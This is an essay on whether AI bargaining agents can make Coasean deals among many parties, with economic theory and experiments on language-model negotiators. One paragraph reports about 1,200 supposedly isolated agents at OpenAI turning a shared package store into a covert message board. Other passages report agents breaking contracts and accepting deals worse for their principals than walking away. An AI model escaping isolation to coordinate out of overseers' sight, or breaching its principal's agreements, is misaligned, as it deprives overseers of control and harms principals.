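Coase had noticed a milder tactic, in which a rancher might enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay more to have it reduced. He dismissed such manoeuvres as preliminaries that do not affect the final result. In Jackson and Wilkie's model they do affect it, because the manoeuvres are themselves binding contracts. A bargaining agent that can bind its principal cheaply and credibly can also make this kind of commitment cheaply and credibly.

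The failure depends on how the parties make their contracts. Ann can make her promise without anyone's consent. Jackson and Wilkie contrast their model with earlier work in which players must agree unanimously on an outcome. Those players reach an efficient outcome if they have enough rounds of voting. Jackson and Wilkie also find that side payments tend to work better with three or more players than with two. Where free contracting fails, they expect institutions to develop, such as limits on which side contracts people may write.

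Geffner and colleagues propose one such institution. In each round, the players can make binding public promises up to a small cap. They then vote on whether to hold another round, and a single vote against is enough to stop. In their example, two players start at 0 each and could move to an outcome worth 10 to one and −3 to the other. The player who gains promises the other 1 more in each of six rounds, which brings them to 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, they stop and return to the original outcome. The cap keeps this threat credible because no player can change the game enough in one round to rule out that outcome.

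They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the largest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. Software could go through thousands of rounds of tiny promises, though two people might tire of it. The proof does not guarantee that the players will reach such an outcome. There are many possible divisions of the gain and each player prefers a different one, so the researchers suggest a default such as an equal split. The players must also know each other's payoffs, which real parties often have reason to hide.

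### Coase's doubts about large numbers

Medema notes that in a 1959 article on broadcasting frequencies, Coase accepted that large numbers of parties and incomplete information could make negotiation too expensive, which strengthens the case for regulation. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, he thought government rules were especially likely to improve matters when many people are affected, as is usually the case with smoke, because handling the problem through the market could cost so much. He did not think this settled the case for regulation, because government rules are also costly and sometimes inappropriate. He wanted economists to study how markets, firms and governments handle such cases in practice.

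Cheap agents address this objection fairly directly. By Coase's own reasoning, if consulting 10,000 residents costs almost nothing, private deals become more attractive relative to regulation. But large numbers of people cause problems even when talking is free. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) reports a proof by Ellingsen and Paltseva that the theorem holds only for one polluter and one victim. With several people on either side, coordination problems among them prevent an efficient result.

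The exception is when the victims do not affect one another, so the polluter can make a separate deal with each. If good windows keep out a factory's noise, the factory can pay for them one house at a time. But it cannot clear its smoke from the air over only one house, so a household that never signed or paid would breathe the same clean air as those that did.

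## How well do AI agents bargain in groups today?

According to Obadia, AI is collapsing the transaction costs that keep people from making deals. An agent can write an offer or read a reply for almost nothing, but a deal among many parties can still be difficult because the numbers of possible combinations of partners and possible agreements grow much faster than the number of parties.

The ten households in the courtyard form 45 pairs. In general, *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each party can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice. There are far more possible coalitions, meaning groups that might make a deal of their own. Each party is either in a given coalition or out of it, so *n* parties can form about 2 to the power *n* coalitions.

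| Parties | Pairs | Coalitions of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | a number with 3,011 digits |

Faster computers help much more with pairs than with coalitions. If a computer can only just check every pair among 30 parties, one a thousand times faster can do so for more than 900. For coalitions, the same speedup raises the limit only from 30 parties to 40.

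An agreement can fail if some of its members would do better on their own, as happened with the two factories and the laundry. To be sure that an agreement is stable, somebody has to check that no coalition of members would do better that way. There are often shortcuts. The ten households are all alike, so checking one coalition of each size is enough. Real parties differ, but with markets, prices and standard contracts they can avoid most of the comparisons. Bargaining agents may need such institutions as much as people do.

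### Barter and money

In an experiment described on the economist Alex Imas's blog, Imas and Krishnan gave each of several AI agents one good and the goal of getting a different one. Each agent could take one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with its target good. Very small groups managed this, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%.

Economists call this the coincidence of wants problem. An apple farmer who wants a chicken can swap with a chicken farmer who wants apples. If the chicken farmer wants an electric toothbrush instead, the apple farmer must first find someone who will trade a toothbrush for apples. Suppose twelve traders each want one of the others' goods, no two want the same good, and the wants are otherwise random. On average, only one of the twelve can get what they want through a direct swap. The others need longer chains, in which someone accepts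 a good they don't want in order to trade it on.

Imas and Krishnan then tried three changes. A central planner, meant to overcome each agent's limited view of the market, improved the results slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs produced a few more trades, but the agents never came to use the IOUs as money, although the models could explain in conversation why doing so would be sensible. Finally, they set up an exchange where agents could bid for goods and sell them for money. The success rate rose to 100%, and the time needed grew only in proportion to the number of agents. In a run with eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

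The failures seem to come more from the agents' lack of skill, or from the rules of the experiment, than from the size of the problem. Twelve agents form only 66 pairs, and a short conventional program that knew what every agent had and wanted could send each good to the agent that wants it. Imas and Krishnan call their agents state of the art, but later models may do better.

The exchange worked because it removed the need to find the right partner. But the researchers supplied the exchange and the money, and they assumed the exchange would run without problems. They conclude that agents will need institutions designed from the top down, including ways to establish identity, settle payments, quote prices and track reputations. This conclusion fits Krier's proposal, which already includes payments, escrow and reputation, but it counts against the simpler idea that it's enough to give everyone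 a capable agent and let the agents talk.

An exchange also suits apples better than silence, which, like smoke-free air, nobody can supply to one household alone.

### Supplied rules and home-made rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, the text-trained systems that run most of today's agents, on four games that are closer to the courtyard. In one, three players each have 1 and decide whether to put it into a common pot. Every contribution returns 0.5 to each player. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A player who holds back while the other two contribute gets 2. The other three games are similar. Without any further rules, the models consistently chose not to cooperate, as the courtyard example predicts for agents that each look after one principal.

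The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. The players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did, or delegate their decision to a mediator. Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator announces in advance what it will do. In the pot game, it could promise to contribute for everyone if all three players delegate to it, and otherwise to contribute nothing. If two players have delegated, the third gets 1.5 by joining them and 1 by staying out.

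Cooperation based on repeated play fell drastically when partners varied. This matters for the choice of mechanism, because a factory meets the same neighbours every night, while a delivery truck may use a street only once. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the most successful models became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms, so the good results did not depend on a few naive models that others could exploit. But the games have only two or three players, the players know all the payoffs, and the mediator and contracts are ready-made.

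Capable agents may be able to make some of the rules themselves. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents separate programming tasks and private deadlines but only one shared machine. Each agent had to reconstruct a program largely by running it, which it could do only during its own time slot. Before each allocation, the agents said which slot they wanted and how many credits they would pay for it. They could then exchange private messages before voting on the order.

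In a study of eight models and more than 1,500 records of their behaviour, newer frontier models often developed lasting arrangements, such as taking turns or returning a favour in a later task. Older and smaller models relied more on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" and gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier deal.

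Nobody gave the agents these norms, which qualifies the barter result. But the agents needed memory that lasted from one task to the next, and they relied on credits, ballots and a scheduler that the researchers supplied. The norms did not always serve the whole group, since some agents formed coalitions and gave a partner the slot even when a rival's request was just as good.

Kumar and colleagues also mention an incident at OpenAI involving far more agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, where they invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files. Agents can therefore coordinate in large groups without much help. But these agents all worked for one company, which had not wanted them to coordinate, so the incident is weak evidence of how well agents would bargain for 1,200 principals with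 conflicting interests.

### Three players and a pile of chips

In ordinary bargaining, people do not know what a deal is worth to the other side. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with groups of three who traded coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone and serves as money. The value of any other colour is drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00 for each player, and only that player knows it. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can sell it to the second for green chips, and they share a gain of $0.70. On each of the nine turns, one player proposes a trade and the other two accept or decline.

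The researchers recruited 216 people, then had AI agents play from the same starting positions. The agents were two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a statistical program written for this game. The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the most it could have gained if all the values had been public and nobody had ended up worse off. The program achieved 74 to 80%, people and GPT-4o 54 to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45%. All of them achieved a smaller share when the number of colours rose from two to four.

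The program rules out values the other players can't have, given their past decisions, and proposes the trade it expects to gain most from. It usually asked for more chips than it offered, and the others often refused. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which they seem to have considered fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model readily accepted.

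The program's lead over people and GPT-4o suggests that groups lose much of the possible gain through poor calculation, which better models could correct. Even perfect players might not capture all of it, though, because they can gain by concealing their values. The similar totals for people and GPT-4o are less reassuring, because an agent that concedes as readily as GPT-4o may do well among copies of itself and badly against a tougher opponent. The experiment didn't test this, because it never mixed the three kinds of player.

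In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study how much people would leave to an agent. Each of 81 groups of three people played three games with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AI was an adviser that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on players' planned moves in another, and a delegate that moved for players and could not be overruled in a third. On every turn, players could choose not to use the AI.

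Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gain in the earlier study. Access to a delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once. The comparison also relies on participants recruited for a different study.

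When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of the players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, and 21% no AI. Zhu and colleagues think the adviser didn't help the groups much because people changed or ignored its good suggestions. Time pressure may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the AI took more than ten of them.

Krier's bargaining agents are delegates, and much of the saving disappears if people insist on approving every move. But people may be right to insist. When a household overrides an agent that was about to accept a noisy Saturday, the agent may have misunderstood what the household wants. In the chip experiment, by contrast, the researchers fixed the value of each chip, so a player who overrode good advice made a mistake. Experiments with people's own belongings, such as Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week staff marketplace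 in December 2025, involve real preferences but have no known best result to compare the deals with.

### Agreeing too easily

An agent that bargains well also has to know when to refuse. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five parties, including a company that proposes a project, the ministry that would fund it and local communities. The parties negotiate over five issues, such as budget and location, each with four options, so there are 1,024 possible packages. A package needs four of the five votes to pass. Each party has a private score for every option and an outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. One party secretly wants the talks to fail.

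The researchers ran some of the models with "reasoning", which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, and some without.

| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
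| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning almost always reached an agreement, the highest rate in the table, but in two-thirds of its agreements a party accepted a package that was worse for it than walking away. DeepSeek V4 Flash also had a high agreement rate, but a smaller share of its agreements left a party worse off. These are all small, fast models, so stronger ones might do better.

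Sarker and colleagues also let agents carry trust scores from one game to the next. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but outcomes did not change significantly unless the agents had instructions for using the scores. With those instructions, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Krier's reputation system would therefore need to record who obstructs a deal, and the agents would need to know how to use that record.

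### Contracts for an uncertain future

Unlike a trade of chips, a ban on night-time noise has to last. Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested lasting agreements, but only between two parties, a customer and a catering supplier. Their agents negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks, during which prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

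When uncertainty was low, the agents wrote workable contracts that benefited both sides. In one setting with high uncertainty, only 3 of 9 model pairings did. A simple program that started with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached did better. The agents also failed to add clauses for foreseeable problems unless the researchers prompted them to. In the courtyard, such a clause might cover the arrival of a machine that makes night running worthwhile. Easy renegotiation could replace some of these clauses, but only if the party that benefits from the old terms agrees to reopen them.

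The agents also broke their contracts in 16 to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to keep. Direct instructions or institutional incentives reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less, so a principal who looked only at profit might prefer an agent that breaks its contracts.

### A dozen buyers and no sale

Negotiations that would each succeed alone can fail when they run in parallel. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine an agent that sells licences to a creator's work and receives a dozen requests at once. It infers high demand and raises its price. The buyers' agents all refuse, so nobody gets a licence, although several buyers would have bought one at a moderate price.

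Suppose each buyer would pay up to 10 and the creator would accept 6. Twelve sales at 6 would bring in 72, but the agent asks each buyer for 15 and earns nothing. It mistook the number of requests for a sign of how much each buyer would pay. A person might notice the mistake and call the buyers back, but agents that follow fixed rules may not. Jurcys and Fenwick give the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two.

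The example is hypothetical, and no one knows how often such failures would occur among thousands of real negotiations. One remedy would be to collect all the bids before setting a price, as an auction does. Someone would have to run the auction, and the agents would have to agree to wait for it.

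## Can one party's refusal block an agreement among many?

An auction suits a seller who can deal with whichever buyers turn up, but some deals need the consent of particular people, such as everyone on a street, and one refusal can block the deal for everyone. A party that withholds this consent is called a holdout. Strategic holdouts would gain from the offer but refuse it to get a better one. Sincere holdouts refuse because they would rather keep what they have.

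In one of Krier's cases, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, and its agent has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. Suppose there are ten homeowners and the developer can afford to pay each of them 70. Each homeowner has a minimum payment she would accept, which only she knows and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The average minimum is 50, so the homeowners' losses total about 500, compared with the 700 the developer can pay. The building is worth more than the harm it does about 99% of the time.

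If the developer offers everyone 70, each resident accepts with probability 0.7. The probability that all ten accept is 0.7 to the power 10, or about 3%. With twenty residents it falls below 0.1%, even though the building is more likely to be worthwhile than with ten.

A resident who turns down 70 has a minimum above 70, so every refusal here is sincere. The developer might do better to pay 95 to a resident whose minimum is 90 and 25 to one whose minimum is 20. But it doesn't know their minimums, and if higher claims bring higher payments, the second resident's faithful agent will also claim 90. If the developer then dismisses both claims as bluffs, it loses the deal with the resident whose minimum really is 90.

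### One buyer and one seller

The same difficulty arises with only two parties. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the range and the odds for the other. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Ideally, a bargaining procedure would have four properties:

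- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.
- Each party does best by reporting its value truthfully if the other does so too.
- Participation is voluntary, so a party that knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure has all four. A simple scheme shows how they conflict. The buyer pays the minimum the seller reports, and the seller receives the maximum the buyer reports, so neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the seller reports 30 and the buyer reports 80, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 80, and someone else has to supply the missing 50, which is the entire gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the subsidy averages about 17, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller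 subsidy is enough.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. In this example, the best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. In one game that achieves this, both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 30 asks for 45 and a buyer with a value of 50 offers about 42, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20.

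Half of all pairs could gain by trading, but only 28% of pairs trade. They still capture 84% of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones. A fixed price of 50, with no haggling, would capture 75%. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. So private information reduces the gain from trade between two parties but need not destroy most of it. It does no harm if the range of possible costs doesn't overlap the range of possible values. If night work is always worth at least 100 to a factory and never costs its neighbour more than 80, they can agree on a payment of 90.

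### Would faster negotiation help?

The theorem applies no matter how many offers agents exchange or how quickly. Suppose each party plays its best strategy in a bargaining game. A mediator could instead ask both parties for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if the false value were true, so its strategy there would not have been the best. Any result that a game can produce is therefore also available from a mediator to whom both parties tell the truth. Economists call this the revelation principle. Because of it, a proof about such mediators covers every bargaining game, including one that uses Forethought's neutral mediator.

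*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) applies the same reasoning to negotiations over several assets. If no efficient mechanism exists, then no bargaining procedure with voluntary participation and no outside money can be efficient, however many rounds it takes. Agents can save time and legal fees, but their principals will still have reasons to conceal what they want.

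Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, thinks the Coase theorem is important only if efficient negotiation is likely. Some economists regard the theorem as a tautology, which says only that people who negotiate efficiently reach efficient outcomes. In Farrell's model of a harm that can vary in size, a procedure can be efficient and reward honesty only if participation is compulsory.

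McKelvey and Page (2000) give that summary of Farrell's result in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*. They also find that the failures tend to favor whoever holds the right. In their model, when a victim has a right to clean air, the victim and the polluter settle on less pollution, on average, than would be efficient. When the polluter has a right to pollute, they settle on more. This result depends on particular assumptions about costs and benefits, but McKelvey and Page also report a substantial bias of this kind in an experiment. The invariance claim can therefore fail even if nobody is short of money.

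### Why larger groups do worse

The result is much more severe for large groups. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision on which everyone must agree. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient change goes to zero as the group grows. They give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

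Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, attributes this to each individual's strong bargaining power. Any procedure has to pay people with small losses enough to stop them from claiming large ones. In a large group, these extra payments exceed what the project brings in.

In the developer's case, suppose there are a thousand residents and the procedure usually lets the building go ahead. One resident's claim then has almost no effect on the decision. If it affected her payment, she would make whichever claim paid best, so everyone must receive roughly the same amount. But a resident whose minimum is close to 100 will take part only for about 100. The developer would therefore have to pay everyone about 100, but it has only 70 for each, and a cleverer series of offers cannot change that.

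Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, trace the problem to people's incentive to lie. Those who would lose from a change exaggerate their losses, and those who would gain understate their gains. Fear of killing a deal they want restrains them, but this fear fades as the group grows because a single lie is less likely to change the outcome.

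Lehrer and Neeman give the real-world example of landowners above a shared oil field, who can extract the oil more efficiently if they run the field as one unit. People generally agreed on this. Yet Lehrer and Neeman cite research finding that in 1975, over a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully under such an arrangement. These figures show that people can agree on the benefits of a deal for decades without making it, though they do not show how much of the delay came from private information and how much from other obstacles.

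Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, replies to Farrell that the inefficiency comes from monopoly power and is not peculiar to externalities. An apple grower who wants a beekeeper's bees to pollinate his trees will offer less than the service is worth to him, and may lose the deal. With many growers and beekeepers, nobody has much influence over the price. A market can then be nearly efficient even though everyone's valuations remain private, as long as a beekeeper can keep her bees away from growers who don't pay. Otherwise growers may prefer to stay out of the agreement and get the pollination for free.

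Each resident in the developer's case is a monopolist, because nobody else can supply her consent. But the developer might have other streets to choose from. With 25 equally good streets of ten residents each, there is a better than even chance that at least one street unanimously accepts the 70. Agents would help here, because they could ask all 25 streets at once. If each street had twenty residents, though, the developer would need almost 870 streets for a better than even chance. And the owner of an existing factory can't switch to other neighbours.

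### A club with one common price

Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to stop one resident from blocking a deal to extract a higher payment. Each homeowner privately enters the minimum she would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy for each homeowner, since overstating her minimum doesn't increase her payment and might prevent the deal.

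Whether he is right depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose it uses the highest entry, so nobody has to accept less than her minimum. If all ten entries are honest, the highest averages 91. The developer can pay the highest entry only if it is 70 or less, which again happens about 3% of the time.

Residents also have a reason to overstate their minimums. If the highest true minimum is 60, the resident who has it can enter 68, and everyone then receives 68. She does not know that hers is the highest, but overstating it makes a difference only if it is. If the residents know that the developer's limit is 70, everyone with a lower minimum can enter 70 at no risk.

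Now suppose the software uses the average entry and binds every member to the result. Honest entries average about 50, and the building nearly always goes ahead. But a resident with a minimum of 90 receives about 50, which leaves her 40 worse off. She would do better to enter 1,000, which pushes the average above 70 and blocks the deal. The software could cap entries at 100, but members would still have reason to exaggerate. In a large club, honest entries would average far below 70, so each member could exaggerate without blocking the deal. If enough members did, the average would exceed the developer's limit.

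The club could let members leave if the price is below their minimum, but this restores the veto. Members can safely enter their true minimums if the entries don't affect the price, as with the developer's original offer of 70, but then all ten accept only 3% of the time. A common price still saves the developer from negotiating with each resident separately and prevents residents from demanding more than their neighbours get, but it cannot satisfy a resident whose true minimum is above it.

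### A fee on high claims

Krier expects some residents to name absurd prices anyway. He would reduce the voting weight of those who do so repeatedly, or charge them an "option fee", a regular payment equal to a percentage of the price they claim. He calls this a Harberger-style tax, after the economist Arnold Harberger. In the usual version, owners state what their property is worth, pay tax on that figure and must sell to anyone who offers it. This discourages them from overstating the value, which would raise their tax, or understating it, which could force them to sell for too little.

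Suppose the fee is 5% a year and two neighbours each own a house that would normally sell for 400,000. One was born in hers and would not leave for less than 1 million. The other is a speculator who would accept 420,000 but also claims 1 million, so both pay 50,000 a year. The speculator can cut his bill to 21,000 by stating his true price. To cut hers, his neighbour would have to understate her price, and the developer might then buy her home for less than it is worth to her. The fee may deter strategic holdouts, but it falls hardest on people who are sincerely attached to their homes, especially if they are poor.

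The right percentage is also hard to find. At a rate of 5%, adding 1,000 to a claim costs 50 a year and brings in an extra 1,000 if a buyer arrives who will pay the higher price. If the chance of this is 5% a year, the expected gain is also 50, so there is no reason to exaggerate. Where buyers are less likely, residents will undervalue their homes to save on the fee. On a site that a developer has already chosen, a sale may be almost certain, and the speculator can pay an extra 4,000 a year to claim 500,000, in the hope of gaining an extra 80,000. The same 5% therefore hardly restrains the holdouts it is meant for.

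Krier considers another safeguard more important. He would make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who would have gained from it, such as future tenants. If a building is worth 300 to future tenants, a resident who blocks it alone owes them 300. Suppose the least she would willingly take for agreeing is 95 and the developer offers 70. She loses 25 by accepting and 300 by refusing, so she accepts. She is then worse off than if the developer had never come, so her participation is no longer voluntary in the sense that the theorems require. The tenants' agents also have a reason to exaggerate how much their principals would lose.

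Krier also suggests that the people who would gain could bargain with the holdouts directly. They could add their own money to the developer's 70, which would help unless each of them left it to the others to pay.

### Giving up the individual veto

More promising replies drop one of the theorems' conditions. If participation doesn't have to be voluntary, the other conditions can all be met. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a procedure by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that is efficient, rewards honesty and needs no outside money, though some people may expect to lose by it. In the example with values between 0 and 100, a seller with a value of 100 would never sell and a buyer with a value of 0 would never buy. Under any efficient procedure that needs no outside money, these two must expect to lose about 17 between them. They would be paying to keep other buyers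 and sellers honest, with no chance of gaining from a trade themselves.

A group can also simply require fewer acceptances. The table gives the chance that the developer's offer of 70 succeeds.

| Residents who must accept | 10 residents | 20 residents | 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | Below 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 80% | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| 60% | 85% | 89% | 99% |

On average, 70% of residents accept. As the group grows, agreement becomes more likely if the rule requires less than that share and less likely if it requires more. A requirement below 70% also takes most of the power from strategic holdouts, because the developer can proceed without them. Sincere holdouts receive 70 like everyone else, but their minimums average 85, so they lose an average of 15 each. Choosing such a rule is a political decision, and the residents would need some way to make it.

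The veto also protects people, which may be why it survives in some laws. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) cites the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which lets a company restructure its outstanding debt only if all its creditors agree. The same paper notes that earlier research had found unanimity inferior to majority rule when proposals were fixed in advance. But a developer can choose its proposal, and if it needs only a simple majority of a hundred residents, it can cut its offer from 70 to 60 and still succeed about 97% of the time.

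People might be more willing to give up the veto before they know how a decision will affect them. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) point out that bargaining over pollution can be efficient if the parties sign the contract before the victim learns how much the pollution bothers her. A resident who does not yet know her minimum expects it to be 50, so she and her neighbours would each accept a binding offer slightly above that. But in this model the party that makes the offer takes the whole expected gain. Here that party is the developer, who would gain almost 20 per resident. Residents whose agents bargained as a group could probably do better.

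Cheap agents could make such early agreements much more common, for example when someone moves to a street. These agreements would suit people who are uncertain about their future preferences, but not a family that already has a child with asthma. A resident who later discovers that her minimum is 90 will also want to get out of a contract that pays her 50.

Another possibility is to change who owns what at the start. Segal and Whinston contrast the theorem for a buyer and a seller with a 1987 result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer on partners who want to dissolve a business. If their shares are equal enough, the partners can reach an efficient outcome even though their values are private. A partner who does not know whether she will end up buying or selling has less reason to misstate her value, because an exaggeration that helps her as a seller would hurt her as a buyer. This could work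 for a shared garden or parking space, but it seems less suitable for a factory and its neighbours, because they already know which of them wants the noise.

The group could also keep the veto and find a subsidy. An extra 30 for each resident would raise the offer to 100, and everyone would accept. For ten residents this costs 300, while the building produces an average gain of only 200. The residents keep the 300, so it isn't wasted, but somebody has to provide it. If the money comes from taxes, taxpayers are compelled to fund an agreement that the residents join voluntarily.

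### Could agents prove what their principals want?

The remaining option is to make the information less private. Krier suggests cryptographic methods for privacy, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs might also make claims more credible.

It would be enough for each agent to prove which of five equal bands its principal's minimum falls in, such as 20 to 40 or 80 to 100, rather than the exact figure. The developer could then pay each resident the top of her band, and nobody would have a reason to refuse. The payments would average 60, which is within the developer's limit of 70. Ten residents would reach a deal almost nine times in ten, and larger groups would do so more often. Two bands, below 50 and above it, would be too crude because the payments would average 75.

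A resident can prove that she has lost rent or that a doctor has diagnosed asthma. With a zero-knowledge proof, her agent might also show that it used a certain program to calculate her minimum from certain records, but it cannot prove that those records reflect what she wants. Someone who expects to be paid for disliking noise can complain about it to her agent for months in advance. The agent may believe her, or it may exaggerate because it serves her. Its claims would be credible only if it could not lie for her and she could not fool it.

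Proving their minimum prices would also weaken many residents' bargaining position. At a flat price of 70, a resident with a minimum of 20 gains 50. Once she proves that her minimum is between 0 and 20, the developer needs to offer her only 20. Goldluecke and Schmitz note that when everyone's values are known, the party making the offer again takes the whole gain. If the developer accepts, the residents could instead give their proofs to a neutral mediator and agree in advance on how to share the gain.

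Staying silent may not keep her minimum private, either. Residents whose minimums are in the top band will want to prove it, because the developer will then pay them 100. The developer can infer that anyone who offers no proof has a minimum below 80. Residents with minimums between 60 and 80 will then want to prove theirs, and so on down to the lowest band. The developer therefore learns most of the information even if nobody has to disclose anything.

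Other people's information can have a similar effect. Pesendorfer shows that the result for large groups can reverse if people's losses are correlated. His example is chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where scientific findings influence everyone's estimate of the harm. A mediator who has heard from everyone else knows more about the last person's likely loss than she would expect, which weakens her position. In his model, a large group can then carry out a project whenever it is efficient. But in the simplest version, people with high losses receive money only if everyone reports a high loss. They are compensated on average, by a huge payment they will almost never get, which is not what a family living beside a factory would mean by compensation.

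The kind of correlation matters too. In Pesendorfer's model, everyone's loss depends on a common factor that nobody knows in advance. Lehrer and Neeman assume instead that people may resemble their neighbours but can infer little about the whole group from what they know about themselves. They find that voluntary bargaining still fails in large groups if the procedure is anonymous, meaning that it ignores who made which report. A procedure that tracked how each person's preferences relate to everyone else's might avoid this failure, but they expect it to be too complicated to be practical for large groups. AI agents might be able to handle the complexity, but a resident's payment would then depend partly on what her neighbours' agents revealed about people like her, even if her own agent disclosed nothing.

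## Why might parties prefer to stay out of an agreement?

A party may also refuse to sign because it expects the others to sign anyway. Such a free rider benefits from the signers' restraint without being bound itself. Requiring fewer signatures gives holdouts less leverage, but it also allows more free riding.

In the courtyard, running a machine for a night gives its owner a benefit of 3 and harms each of the ten households, including the owner's, by 1. Suppose a ban binds only the households that come to a meeting and sign it. If nine sign, each of them gets −1, while the tenth keeps its machine running and gets 2, instead of the 0 it would get if it signed too.

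The other households can reason in the same way, and each signer does better by leaving until only four remain. If one of those four leaves, the remaining three would only break even by keeping their machines off, so suppose they switch them back on. The household that left then ends at −7 instead of −6. With four signatures, the signers end at −6 each and the other six households at −3 each, for a total of −42. The total would be −70 without any ban and 0 if everyone had signed.

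Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked a step before bargaining. If an agreement is really voluntary, each party first decides on its own whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain as Coase described. In their model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient one. This is a problem for bargaining agents, which reduce transaction costs but don't eliminate them. As a remedy, Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion.

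Even four signatures are uncertain, because every household would rather be one of the six that don't sign. If the households decide independently, there is an equilibrium in which each comes to the meeting with a probability of about 20%. At least four then come only 13% of the time. Otherwise, all ten machines run. Agents could fix this part of the problem with a shared random signal that names the four signers, much like the traffic light in Krier's comparison. No household would gain by ignoring the signal. With four signers, though, the courtyard still only gets to −42.

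Hong and Lim (2016) had volunteers play Dixit and Olson's game and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than the model predicts, particularly when there were more players. They found little evidence that letting the players talk beforehand helped. If the same is true of agents, being able to exchange thousands of messages will not make their principals join.

### Refusing now and paying later

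Free riding can be worthwhile even when a group can exclude outsiders from the benefit, as it cannot with silence. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives an example in which two families live on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and share the gain equally, each is 8 better off.

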